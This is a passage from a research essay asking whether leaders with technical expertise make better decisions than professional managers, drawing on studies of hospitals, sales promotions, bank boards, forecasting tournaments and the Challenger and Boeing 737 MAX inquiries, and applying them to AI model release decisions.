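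Chief executives made a limited difference to hospital death rates in Chile. Hospital and patient characteristics explained about 70% of the variation, and adding the chief executive's identity raised this to 75%.

### The best seller becomes the boss

In their 1969 book *The Peter Principle*, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull made fun of promoting people for being good at a different job. They wrote that "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". People who are promoted whenever they do their current job well stop rising when they reach a job they do badly. Economists now use "Peter Principle" more narrowly, to mean that firms promote their best workers rather than those who would make the best managers.

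*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied promotions among sales staff, whose performance is easy to measure. It used records from 131 American firms for 2005 to 2011, covering 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers. It rated managers by comparing how much the same salesperson sold under different bosses, so a manager got no credit for inheriting a strong team.

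Firms were more likely to promote better salespeople, whose teams then did worse. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 214 firms. In that version, doubling someone's sales raised their chance of promotion by 14.3%. Among those promoted, having sold twice as much was associated with a 7.5% decline in each subordinate's sales.

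These figures alone don't prove that firms had the wrong priorities. A firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably noticed some other talent, so mediocre sellers who are promoted should be good managers on average. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting a lot of staff that month. Even among these, the top sellers made worse managers, which suggests that firms had held them to a lower standard. Average managerial quality would have been an estimated 30% higher if firms had promoted people purely for their promise as managers. People who had often shared sales with colleagues made better managers, but firms didn't consistently take this into account.

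The firms may have had good reasons to promote their top sellers. The hope of promotion keeps salespeople working hard, and passing over the top seller can look like favouritism. Firms also gave sales less weight when the new manager would run a large team, as you would expect if they knew that the best sellers were not always the best managers.

Benson and colleagues could compare promoted salespeople only with each other, not with managers from outside the trade. They found that, among people who all know the work, the best performer often isn't the best boss. In the older research on scientists, by contrast, a supervisor's technical skill was the best predictor of creative work. This may be because a sales manager can see each person's results on a screen, while a research supervisor has to judge whether a half-finished idea is any good. The sales managers in the study also had only about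 five subordinates each, so it's uncertain how much the finding applies to chief executives.

### Varied careers and business degrees

Some of the evidence for general management skill comes from research on inventions. In *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?* (2017), Custódio, Ferreira and Matos studied companies in the S&P 1,500, an index of American listed firms, from 1993 to 2003. They scored each chief executive on the number of positions, firms and industries he or she had worked in, and on whether he or she had already been a chief executive elsewhere or worked for a conglomerate. Companies whose chief executive scored one standard deviation higher filed 7% to 19% more patents, depending on the statistical model. Their patents also drew on and influenced a wider range of technologies.

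Custódio and colleagues offer two explanations. Generalists bring ideas from other industries, and they are freer to take risks because they find another job more easily. After a forced exit, they took an average of eight months to find a new position, compared with twenty for specialists. *Generalists versus specialists* (2013), an earlier paper by the same three economists, found that generalists also earned 19% more.

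An innovative company may prefer to hire a generalist, so the researchers checked whether patents rose when a chief's generalist score went up while he or she stayed at the same company, for instance after joining another firm's board. Patents did rise, which rules out many other explanations, though something else might have changed at the same time. The researchers also used differences between states' laws on non-compete agreements, which can push people to switch industries, but they concede that this doesn't fully settle how companies and chiefs find each other.

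A generalist in this sense needn't lack technical knowledge. An engineer who had run factories in three industries would score higher than a finance director who had spent a whole career at one company. So the patent study doesn't show that professional managers are better at innovation than technical experts. It also seems to conflict with the Danish profit data, in which chief executives with decades in one industry did best. But the two studies measure different outcomes, and the Danish data include every company in the country, while the American study covers only listed ones.

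Having a business education is closer to what people mean by being a professional manager. *Eclipse of Rent Sharing* defines a "business manager" as a chief executive with any degree from a business school. Within five years of a business manager replacing a chief executive without a business degree, workers' earnings at American listed companies were 6% lower than they would otherwise have been, and wages at Danish firms were 3% lower. Return on assets rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries, and the American companies' stock market returns rose by about 5%. But output, investment, employment and productivity didn't improve, and R&D spending didn't detectably change in the American companies.

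Companies often look for a new kind of leader when they're in trouble, so the economists repeated the analysis using only cases where the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. The results were similar. When foreign demand raised value added per worker by 10% at Danish firms, chiefs without business degrees raised wages by about 1.7%, while those with business degrees didn't raise them.

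More employees, especially better-paid ones, left under business-educated chiefs. Such departures seriously harm an organisation that depends on specialists who are hard to replace. The opposite happened with doctors in Chile. Muñoz and Otero suggest that a public hospital's chief has less room to cut pay because wages follow public-sector scales. They also think that trained managers who choose public service may care more about its purpose.

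### Whether core knowledge and management skill add up

| Study | Setting | Comparison | Outcome | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall on hospitals | Top American hospitals, 2009 | Doctors and other chief executives | Doctors' hospitals scored 8–9 points higher | Weak: one year, and good hospitals may choose doctors |
| Goodall and colleagues on departments | 58 American economics departments | More and less cited heads | More articles in leading journals under cited heads | Moderate: follows departments over time, but deans choose many heads |
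| Goodall and Pogrebna | Formula 1 teams over almost sixty years | Former drivers and other team heads | More top-three finishes under drivers | Moderate: objective results, but teams choose their heads |
| Muñoz and Otero | 182 Chilean public hospitals | Before and after open recruitment with higher pay | Deaths 8% lower, mainly under trained managers | Strong for the reform, weaker for training |
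| Benson and colleagues | Sales staff at 131 American firms | Strong and weak sellers after promotion | Lower sales in teams led by strong sellers | Fairly strong, but only for managers of small teams |
| Custódio and colleagues | American listed companies | Varied and narrow careers | 7–19% more patents | Moderate: tracks the same chiefs, but companies choose them |
| *Eclipse of Rent Sharing* | American and Danish firms | Chiefs with and without business degrees | Lower pay, higher profitability, no extra output | Strong: includes retirements and deaths |
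| Janke and colleagues | English public hospitals | The same chief at different hospitals | Little lasting effect | Fairly strong, but many stays were short |

Most of these findings conflict less than they seem to. Goodall's ideal leader is an expert who is also a good manager, and the Chilean hospitals improved by replacing doctors who had never studied management. Goodall's hospital study didn't record management training, so doctors who had it might account for the whole advantage she found.

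The Chilean results conflict with her view on one point. If the benefits of medical knowledge and management skill simply added together, doctors with management training should have done better than other trained chiefs, but they did about the same. The estimates are imprecise enough to hide a real difference of several percentage points in either direction, so the results don't prove that medical knowledge is useless to a chief executive.

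One doctor in charge of a Chilean hospital gave the civil service a reason to expect a larger difference between chiefs who were doctors and those who weren't. Medical staff could tell a chief from outside medicine, "You don't understand this, you can't comment", and end the discussion. This may well have happened. But the doctors still decided how to treat patients, and much of the chief's job was to find and keep staff and get them the equipment they needed. A non-doctor could do this well without being able to win a clinical argument. Medical training would matter more if the chief had to overrule the doctors on a medical question or choose between two camps of them.

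Inventors who become chief executives are another sort of hybrid. Lin, Patel and Oghazi (2021) treated their general ability and managerial ability separately. Companies whose inventor chiefs had higher general ability innovated more, but those with chiefs of higher managerial ability innovated less, which surprised the researchers. So adding management skill to technical knowledge may help or hurt, depending on the kind of skill. Generalising about hybrids is hard because "management skill" can mean a varied career in one study and a diploma in health administration in another.

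### Ordinary results and rare disasters

Researchers can study deaths, sales, patents and profits because there are so many of them. The average hospital in the Chilean data had 42 deaths a quarter, so a better chief can visibly reduce deaths within three years. Otero told Columbia Business School that a hospital must get many different things right to reduce deaths, so a fall in deaths seems a reasonable test of everyday competence.

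None of these studies measured whether leaders prevented the kind of accident that an organisation might have once in thirty years, or never. That would be hard to measure, because if you followed a few hundred chief executives for a decade, nearly all of them, careful or careless, would finish without a disaster.

Some of the qualities that improve ordinary results might make disasters more likely. Custódio and colleagues think generalists innovate partly because a failure does their careers less harm. That is useful when the worst outcome is a product nobody buys, but you might prefer a chief executive with more to lose when a failure could hurt people outside the company.

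English hospitals show how ordinary measures can miss serious harm. For most of the years Janke and colleagues studied, the government's targets were mainly about finances and waiting times, and chief executives who missed them could lose their jobs. The government added clinical quality measures only from 2011, after an investigation uncovered appalling practices at one hospital, Mid Staffordshire.

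## Does technical knowledge make leaders better judges of risk?

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 hit hundreds of banks at once, sinking some (HBOS in Britain, for example) and leaving others almost unhurt, so researchers could study it almost as they study hospital deaths or sales. Because banks publish who sits on their boards, economists could check whether boards that understood finance lost less money. In Germany they did, and in Spain savings banks with better-qualified chairs had fewer bad loans. But one large study in the United States found that banks whose boards understood finance did worse.

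*Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers the careers of about 32,000 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. At the median bank, only one in seven outside directors (those who aren't also executives there) had ever held a managerial job in banking. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in 2008, had directors with backgrounds in theatre and broadcasting, and only one with prior banking experience.

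### Inexperienced boards in Germany and Spain

Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints the executives and checks their work. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) looked up the careers of the 593 supervisory board members of the 29 largest German banks. They gave each member one point for each of fourteen criteria met. Three criteria concerned education, such as having a degree in economics. Six concerned finance, such as having worked in financial markets since 1990, and five concerned management, such as having been an executive. Hau and Thum then added up the losses and write-downs that 25 of the banks had reported between January 2007 and September 2008.

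Hau and Thum found that banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less. An increase of one standard deviation in a board's financial experience went with losses 46% smaller, relative to the bank's assets. Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses. The management result is directly relevant here because the study's management criteria are fairly close to what a professional manager would bring. But with only 25 banks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Boards with more financial experience also tended to have more management experience, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

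Much of the difference was between private and state-owned banks. The owners of state banks gave many board seats to politicians and officials. Among directors representing the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in financial markets, compared with 10% at state banks. For American markets, where the mortgage losses began, the figures were 21% and 3%. Adjusted for size, the state banks' losses were on average three times those of the private banks.

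A weak board might be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, because a chief executive who wants to take wild risks has reason to prefer directors who won't notice. Hau and Thum tried to get around this by looking only at the inexperience that came from state ownership and political appointments, which a chief executive can't control. Inexperience was still linked to losses. However, state ownership could also have led to losses in other ways. Hau and Thum discuss the possibility that some state banks had no very profitable business of their own and bought risky assets to make up for it.

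*Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) studied the chairs of Spain's *cajas*, savings banks that had no shareholders and gave part of their profits to charitable foundations. Many cajas had lent heavily to property developers during the housing boom. Their chairs had real executive power, and people commonly saw the post as a job for retiring politicians. Of the 45 most recent chairs, about half had worked in banking before and a third had done postgraduate study. For each caja, Cuñat and Garicano averaged the backgrounds of all its chairs since 2001, weighted by time in office, and compared these averages with the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay by July 2009.

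The average share of bad loans at the cajas, Spain's savings banks, was about 4%. It was 1.2 percentage points higher where the chair had no banking experience, 1.0 points higher where the chair had no postgraduate education, and 0.8 points higher where the chair had held public office. Together, these differences would take an average caja from about 4% to 7%. The make-up of the rest of the board mattered much less. Three cajas in the Basque Country did very well with some of the most political boards in Spain.

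At CajaSur, an Andalusian savings bank whose last three chairs were Catholic priests with theology degrees, 7.8% of loans had gone bad. The figure was 2.9% at Unicaja, another Andalusian savings bank, which an economist with a doctorate had led since 1991. Cuñat and Garicano think a chair can't really delegate decisions about how much risk the whole loan book carries, and that one who knows no finance will lose any argument with the mathematicians on the trading desk. Much the same worry applies to an AI developer's chief executive who can't follow the safety team's reasoning.

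Cajas with experienced chairs also had somewhat higher returns in 2006, so they don't seem to have missed out on the boom by being cautious. But a caja sensible enough to appoint a banker may also have been sensible about lending, and the researchers say they can't prove cause. They also left out one caja that the Bank of Spain had taken over. They thought its reported bad-loan rate of 17.3% reflected different accounting. Including it makes the result for postgraduate education statistically insignificant.

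### Financial experts on American boards

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. Directors counted as experts if they worked in a financial firm, had a finance job in another kind of company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. About a quarter of independent directors qualified, and more than a fifth of the banks had no independent director who did.

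Share prices at these banks fell by about 40% on average over 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of experts was associated with a further fall of about 5 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for differences in the banks' property lending and funding, this link disappeared across the whole sample but remained among the larger banks. Larger banks with more experts also held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Across the whole sample, banks with more experts had more volatile share prices, and their shares had done better in 2006, before the crisis.

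Minton and colleagues are cautious about claiming that financial expertise causes risk-taking, since a bank inclined to take risks may also prefer to recruit financial experts. They looked for one version of this, in which a powerful chief executive picks compliant experts to approve a strategy already chosen, and found no evidence of it.

Fernandes and Fich (2009) reached a different answer in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, a study of 398 American banks. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns in the crisis, were less likely to fail and received less bailout money. Minton and colleagues suspect that the two studies' results differ because Fernandes and Fich used different banks and statistical controls, and measured expertise by years in banking. A later version of the Fernandes and Fich study, *Are Outside Directors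 with Greater Board Tenure Valuable?* (2016), found that financial experience directors had gained through long service on their own bank's board helped more than experience they had gained elsewhere. If that's right, knowing the particular institution well may matter more than knowing the industry.

Even in Germany the evidence is mixed. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the board took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

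Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, list later studies from more than a dozen countries and conclude that most of them link competent boards with better performance. Their table omits Minton and colleagues but includes another American study in which financial experience was associated with weaker risk management and lower share returns. In a study of 20 Chinese banks, also in the table, banks did better with more financial experience on the board and worse with more managerial experience. Most of the studies in the table measure ordinary profitability, which is weak evidence of whether a board could have foreseen a disaster.

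Hau and colleagues also checked whether German bank boards had improved since the crisis. A 2009 law requires supervisory boards to have, as a group, the knowledge and experience to do their job. The financial regulator can object to candidates but has rejected very few. When the researchers scored the boards of the 17 surviving banks again in 2023, most had become only slightly more competent, and the public banks' boards were still well behind.

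### Who pays when the bet goes wrong

The American result makes more sense given that bank directors have a legal duty to shareholders, who may not bear all the losses from a failed bet. Suppose a bank has 5 of its shareholders' money and 95 from depositors, whom the government insures. It makes a bet that is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 20. If the bet succeeds, the shareholders gain 20. If it fails, they lose their 5 and the government covers the other 15. On average, the bet gains nothing for society as a whole but gains 7.5 for the shareholders. A director who understands finance will see this more clearly than one who doesn't.

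Minton and colleagues favour this explanation, but in a 2011 summary of the study they also suggest that people who are familiar with complicated financial products are more comfortable letting their bank buy them. Both explanations could be true, and the researchers left it to others to test which matters more. Ferreira and colleagues cite two studies that fit the first explanation. One found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, and the other found that financial firms with more independent boards had larger losses.

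The cajas had no shareholders to reward a gamble of this kind, so their chairs would have used their expertise mainly to make sound loans. The German figures fit this explanation less well, since private banks, which do have shareholders, lost less than state banks. Part of the difference between the studies may come from whom the researchers were comparing. In Germany and Spain, many of the people in charge knew almost nothing about finance, and a little knowledge may have been enough to prevent some very bad decisions. The American definition of an expert was also broad. It included accountants at manufacturing companies, and only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers.

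Knowing the business seems to help people avoid blunders, but it doesn't make them careful about losses that fall on someone else. The second point probably applies to AI companies too, because a developer whose model did enormous damage would pay only part of the cost and could go bankrupt before paying even that.

### Being sure and being right

A leader can know a subject well and still misjudge how far to trust that knowledge. *Calibration* is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely will happen. *Overconfidence* means being surer than your accuracy warrants. Good judgement of risk takes more than calibration. If one AI model in ten is dangerous, someone who gives every model a 10% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the dangerous ones.

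Weather forecasters tend to be well calibrated, largely because they find out the next day whether it rained. Many experts get no such feedback. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than well-read non-specialists and worse than simple statistical rules. They were also overconfident. Those who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily.

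Tetlock later helped run a team in a forecasting competition that American intelligence agencies funded. A small group of its volunteers, whom he called *superforecasters*, did much better than the rest year after year. Few were specialists in what they were predicting. They tended to start from how often similar things had happened before, revise their estimates in small steps and track their accuracy.

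Political pundits aren't a perfect stand-in for AI researchers. A researcher deciding whether a model can help with a cyberattack has test results, which are better evidence than a pundit has when predicting a coup. But nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, so researchers get very little feedback on their judgements about the worst risks.

Founders, who lead most of the big AI companies, may be especially prone to overconfidence. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at large American listed companies and found the founders more overconfident. They judged overconfidence by the tone of chief executives' tweets and comments to investors, their companies' earnings forecasts, and how long they held share options instead of cashing them in. According to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*,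 investors don't seem to notice founders' overconfidence, which helps make their companies overpriced. A survey of Chinese chief executives, *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, also found that founders take more risk than hired chief executives.

This evidence is about founders rather than technical experts. A hired chief executive may be an engineer, and a founder may be a salesperson who has never written code. Lee and colleagues call hired chief executives "professional CEOs", but the term covers both managers and promoted specialists. There is also a survivor effect, because founders of large companies succeeded with a bet that most people thought foolish. That record gives them unusually good reasons to trust themselves, but it may not help them much with a question such as whether a safety test has missed something.

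### How well AI specialists predict AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, compared specialists with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in one of these subjects. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

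By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. These questions covered topics such as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and scores on AI tests. The institute's accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so specialist knowledge gave no general advantage over forecasting skill.

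On AI the specialists seem to have done better. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the Institute's figures for AI progress show that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that later occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than there was. The most likely reason for the difference is that people close to the research had a better idea of what was coming, while superforecasters relied on the past, which was a poor guide to a field that was speeding up.

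I would not lean on those two numbers too heavily.

The tournament's results come from only a few questions, and several surprises on related questions count as roughly one. Good forecasters also give low probabilities to some events that then happen, so this kind of average doesn't test calibration. The tournament's experts came from several fields, so the score may not reflect AI specialists alone.

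The groups disagreed much more about catastrophe. In the same summary, the median expert estimated a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Debate barely changed either group's estimates. AI researchers also disagree among themselves. No one can score these forecasts yet, and the near-term results don't show which group to believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts aren't all AI specialists. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 of them, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while the rest were economists and staff of policy think tanks. In June 2026 the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the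 first time the panel had revised its answers to an earlier question. Repeating questions should show over time who changes their mind when the evidence changes.

Even reading such forecasts takes some skill. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute corrected its first report on the panel after a critic who writes as titotal explained an error in how it had handled one question. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the Institute's short summary of another survey left out important qualifications in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest here, since its business is superforecasting. But a chief executive or minister who sees only the summary could not tell whether the complaint was right.

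AI specialists probably have an advantage in predicting what AI will soon be able to do, but no proven advantage in judging how confident to be in their predictions. Predicting progress is also a different task from deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

### A worked example of a release decision

This example illustrates how accuracy and confidence interact. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 19 units of harm, and holding back a safe one does 1, because people lose the benefit of using it. The leader should release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5%. At exactly 5%, the expected harm from releasing it (0.05 × 19) equals the expected harm from holding it back (0.95 × 1).

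Without further information, the risk that a model is unsafe is 10%, and the leader should hold back every model. Nine in ten are safe, so the average loss from this policy is 0.90 per model.

Now suppose the leader reads the test results and reaches a verdict of "all clear" or "alarm". The verdict is right with probability *a*, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Mistakes about dangerous models add 0.1 × (1 − *a*) × 19 to the expected loss, and mistakes about safe ones add 0.9 × (1 − *a*) × 1, for a total of 2.8 × (1 − *a*).

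| Accuracy of the verdict | Risk after an "all clear" | Risk after an alarm | Average cost of following the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.6% | 17.1% | 0.98 |
| 68% | 5.0% | 19.1% | 0.90 |
| 85% | 1.9% | 38.6% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 0.28 |

The case for technical knowledge is that following the verdicts of a leader who is right 85% of the time cuts the average cost from 0.90, the cost of holding everything back, to 0.42. If the leader is right less than about 68% of the time, holding everything back is better.

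A leader may be right only 65% of the time, perhaps because they are a brilliant model builder judging a biological risk. If 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, this leader gives an "all clear" to 35 of them and to 585 of the 900 safe ones. The real risk after an "all clear" is therefore 35 out of 620, or 5.6%, just above the threshold, so the leader should hold the model back. But a leader who believes the verdict is 90% accurate calculates a risk of 1.2% and releases it. This leader's average loss is 0.98, which is worse than if they had known nothing and held back every model.

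With these numbers, overconfidence adds only 0.08 to the average loss, and excessive modesty adds more. A leader who is right 85% of the time but believes it is 65% holds back every model, for an average loss of 0.90 instead of 0.42. Overconfidence becomes the larger problem when the possible harm is much greater. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 99 instead of 19, a verdict has to be about 92% accurate to be worth following. A leader who is right 65% of the time but believes it is 95% then has an average loss of 3.78, compared with 0.90 for holding back every model.

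The example can also reproduce the American banks' problem. If the cost is again 19, but the company bears only 1 of it and the public bears the rest, releasing a dangerous model is no worse for the company than holding back a safe one. The company therefore gains from releasing any model with a risk below 50%. A leader with 85% accuracy who serves only the company will release a model even after an alarm, when the risk is 38.6%, so the leader's expertise makes no difference to the decision. Every model is released, and the average cost to the company and the public together is 1.90, more than twice the cost of holding them all back.

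A manager who can't judge the evidence can still use advisers. Suppose one adviser is right 85% of the time and another 65%, and the manager doesn't know which is which. Picking one at random gives an average loss of 0.70. Releasing a model only when both say "all clear" reduces the loss to about 0.50. That is not much worse than the 0.42 for a leader who knows which adviser to trust. This works only if the advisers make mistakes independently. If they trained in the same companies and are reading the same test results, they will often be wrong together, and the second opinion will add much less.

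## What have accident inquiries found about leaders' technical knowledge?

Accident investigators can read the memos and question the people involved, so they can often trace a warning from the specialist who raised it to the person who stopped it, which studies that average across hundreds of banks can't do. In the best-documented case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, several of the managers usually said to have overruled the engineers were engineers themselves.

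### The night before Challenger's launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, tried to delay the next morning's launch. Thiokol built each booster in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep the burning gas inside. Ignition bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to move across its groove to seal the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. On the coldest flight so far, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past the first ring and left jet-black soot behind it. Given the forecast, the rings would be at 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

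The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's telephone conference between Thiokol and officials from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, backed him. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, saw no link between temperature and damage, since gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. He complained that a 53°F limit might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol then asked to leave the line for five minutes, but stayed off for thirty.

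Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers who knew the seals best, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president who ran the Utah operation, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason polled the senior managers but not the engineers, and Thiokol changed its advice.

Mason told the Presidential Commission that the company couldn't calculate the effect of the cold, so somebody had to use judgement. He hoped that Lund hadn't taken the remark about hats as pressure, but admitted that it "could be interpreted that way". Lund's explanation was that Thiokol normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't.

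Lund ran Thiokol's engineering department, and the Online Ethics Center describes Kilminster as an engineer in a management position. Hardy was the senior Marshall engineer on the call, and William Lucas, Marshall's director, had a doctorate in metallurgy. All four were technical experts or hybrids, and rockets were their organisations' core work. The same was true of Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager at the launch site who kept arguing for a delay while his colleagues conferred in Utah. He had a degree in chemical engineering and a master's in engineering administration. You couldn't have predicted from their training which side each man would take.

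The warning stopped two levels below the top. Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had settled the matter. At about 11:30 that night they telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and discussed the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning they told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. The launch director said afterwards that he would have held the launch if he had known. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had invited a safety or quality specialist to the conference. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

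### What the experts missed

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, gives an account more sympathetic to the managers. They had studied the joint for years and sincerely thought it was safe. They also had reason to find Thiokol's presentation weak, because the engineers had no statistics to support it. The discussion centered on two flights with gas leaks, one cold and one warm, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

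Including the flights without damage would have made the link between cold and O-ring problems clearer. Only three of the 20 earlier flights at 66°F or above had problems with the O-rings in these joints, compared with all four colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with problems would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. Nobody in the conference plotted damage against temperature, although anyone there could have done so in a few minutes.

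The engineers therefore had the right answer but couldn't prove it, and the people who rejected it knew enough engineering to find the gaps in their argument. A manager with no technical background might have deferred to Thiokol's first recommendation, or might have accepted Mulloy's confident reply. There are several kinds of technical knowledge, and someone trained in statistics would probably have been more useful than either type of manager.

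Long experience may have made things worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote the best-known study of the accident, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found that NASA came to regard damaged O-rings as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. An outsider told that hot gas was burning through a seal might have been more alarmed than the people who had seen it many times.

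### Boeing under managers and engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The model had new software, called MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

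Many people blame the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's change of leadership. They say Boeing was a great engineering company until it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and executives who cared more about the share price took over. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) discusses the merger and Boeing's changing culture in its history of the company. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, far from most of its engineers. James McNerney, who launched the MAX in 2011, had a Harvard MBA and had come from 3M and General Electric.

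But the leaders' biographies don't all fit this version. Phil Condit, the chief executive who agreed to the merger and moved the headquarters, was an aeronautical engineer. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and said openly that he wanted Boeing to run like a business, had a degree in physics. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive from 2015 until the end of 2019, had studied aerospace engineering and joined Boeing as an intern in 1985. Under Muilenburg, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail, won approval for the aircraft and kept it flying for more than four months after the first crash.

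Defenders of either McNerney or Muilenburg can blame the other. Boeing made the basic decisions on cost, schedule and pilot training before Muilenburg took over in 2015, and a new chief executive inherits thousands of choices that nobody thinks to show him. But after the first crash, the main question was whether MCAS could bring down another aircraft, and few chief executives were better qualified than Muilenburg to ask that technical question.

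Engineers also made some of the mistakes. The House Transportation Committee listed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers first among the causes, followed by management's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For example, the engineers assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and respond within about four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. Democratic staff wrote the report, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes, but its account of the engineering is hardly partisan.

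Some people inside Boeing did see the danger. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Such concerns got an inadequate response or none, according to AirInsight (2020). Most never left the programme, so Muilenburg's training couldn't help. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes. After the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg himself, but Boeing didn't stop the line.

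The FAA's oversight was weak for a related reason. Some of the people who certified the 737 Max on the agency's behalf were Boeing employees, and the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, set aside no regular time to discuss safety and didn't require executives to report safety problems. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the main claim go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The two sides settled that November for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

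Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to have at least three such directors. It had to keep the chair and chief executive roles separate, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the FAA. The ombudsperson may matter as much as the director's expertise, because an aerospace engineer on the old board would have known what to ask about MCAS only after somebody had told the board that it existed.

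Boeing has run into trouble under chief executives with and without engineering training. Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, had trained as an accountant, and he was in charge when a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024. Later that year Boeing appointed Kelly Ortberg, a mechanical engineer.

### HBOS and its capable board

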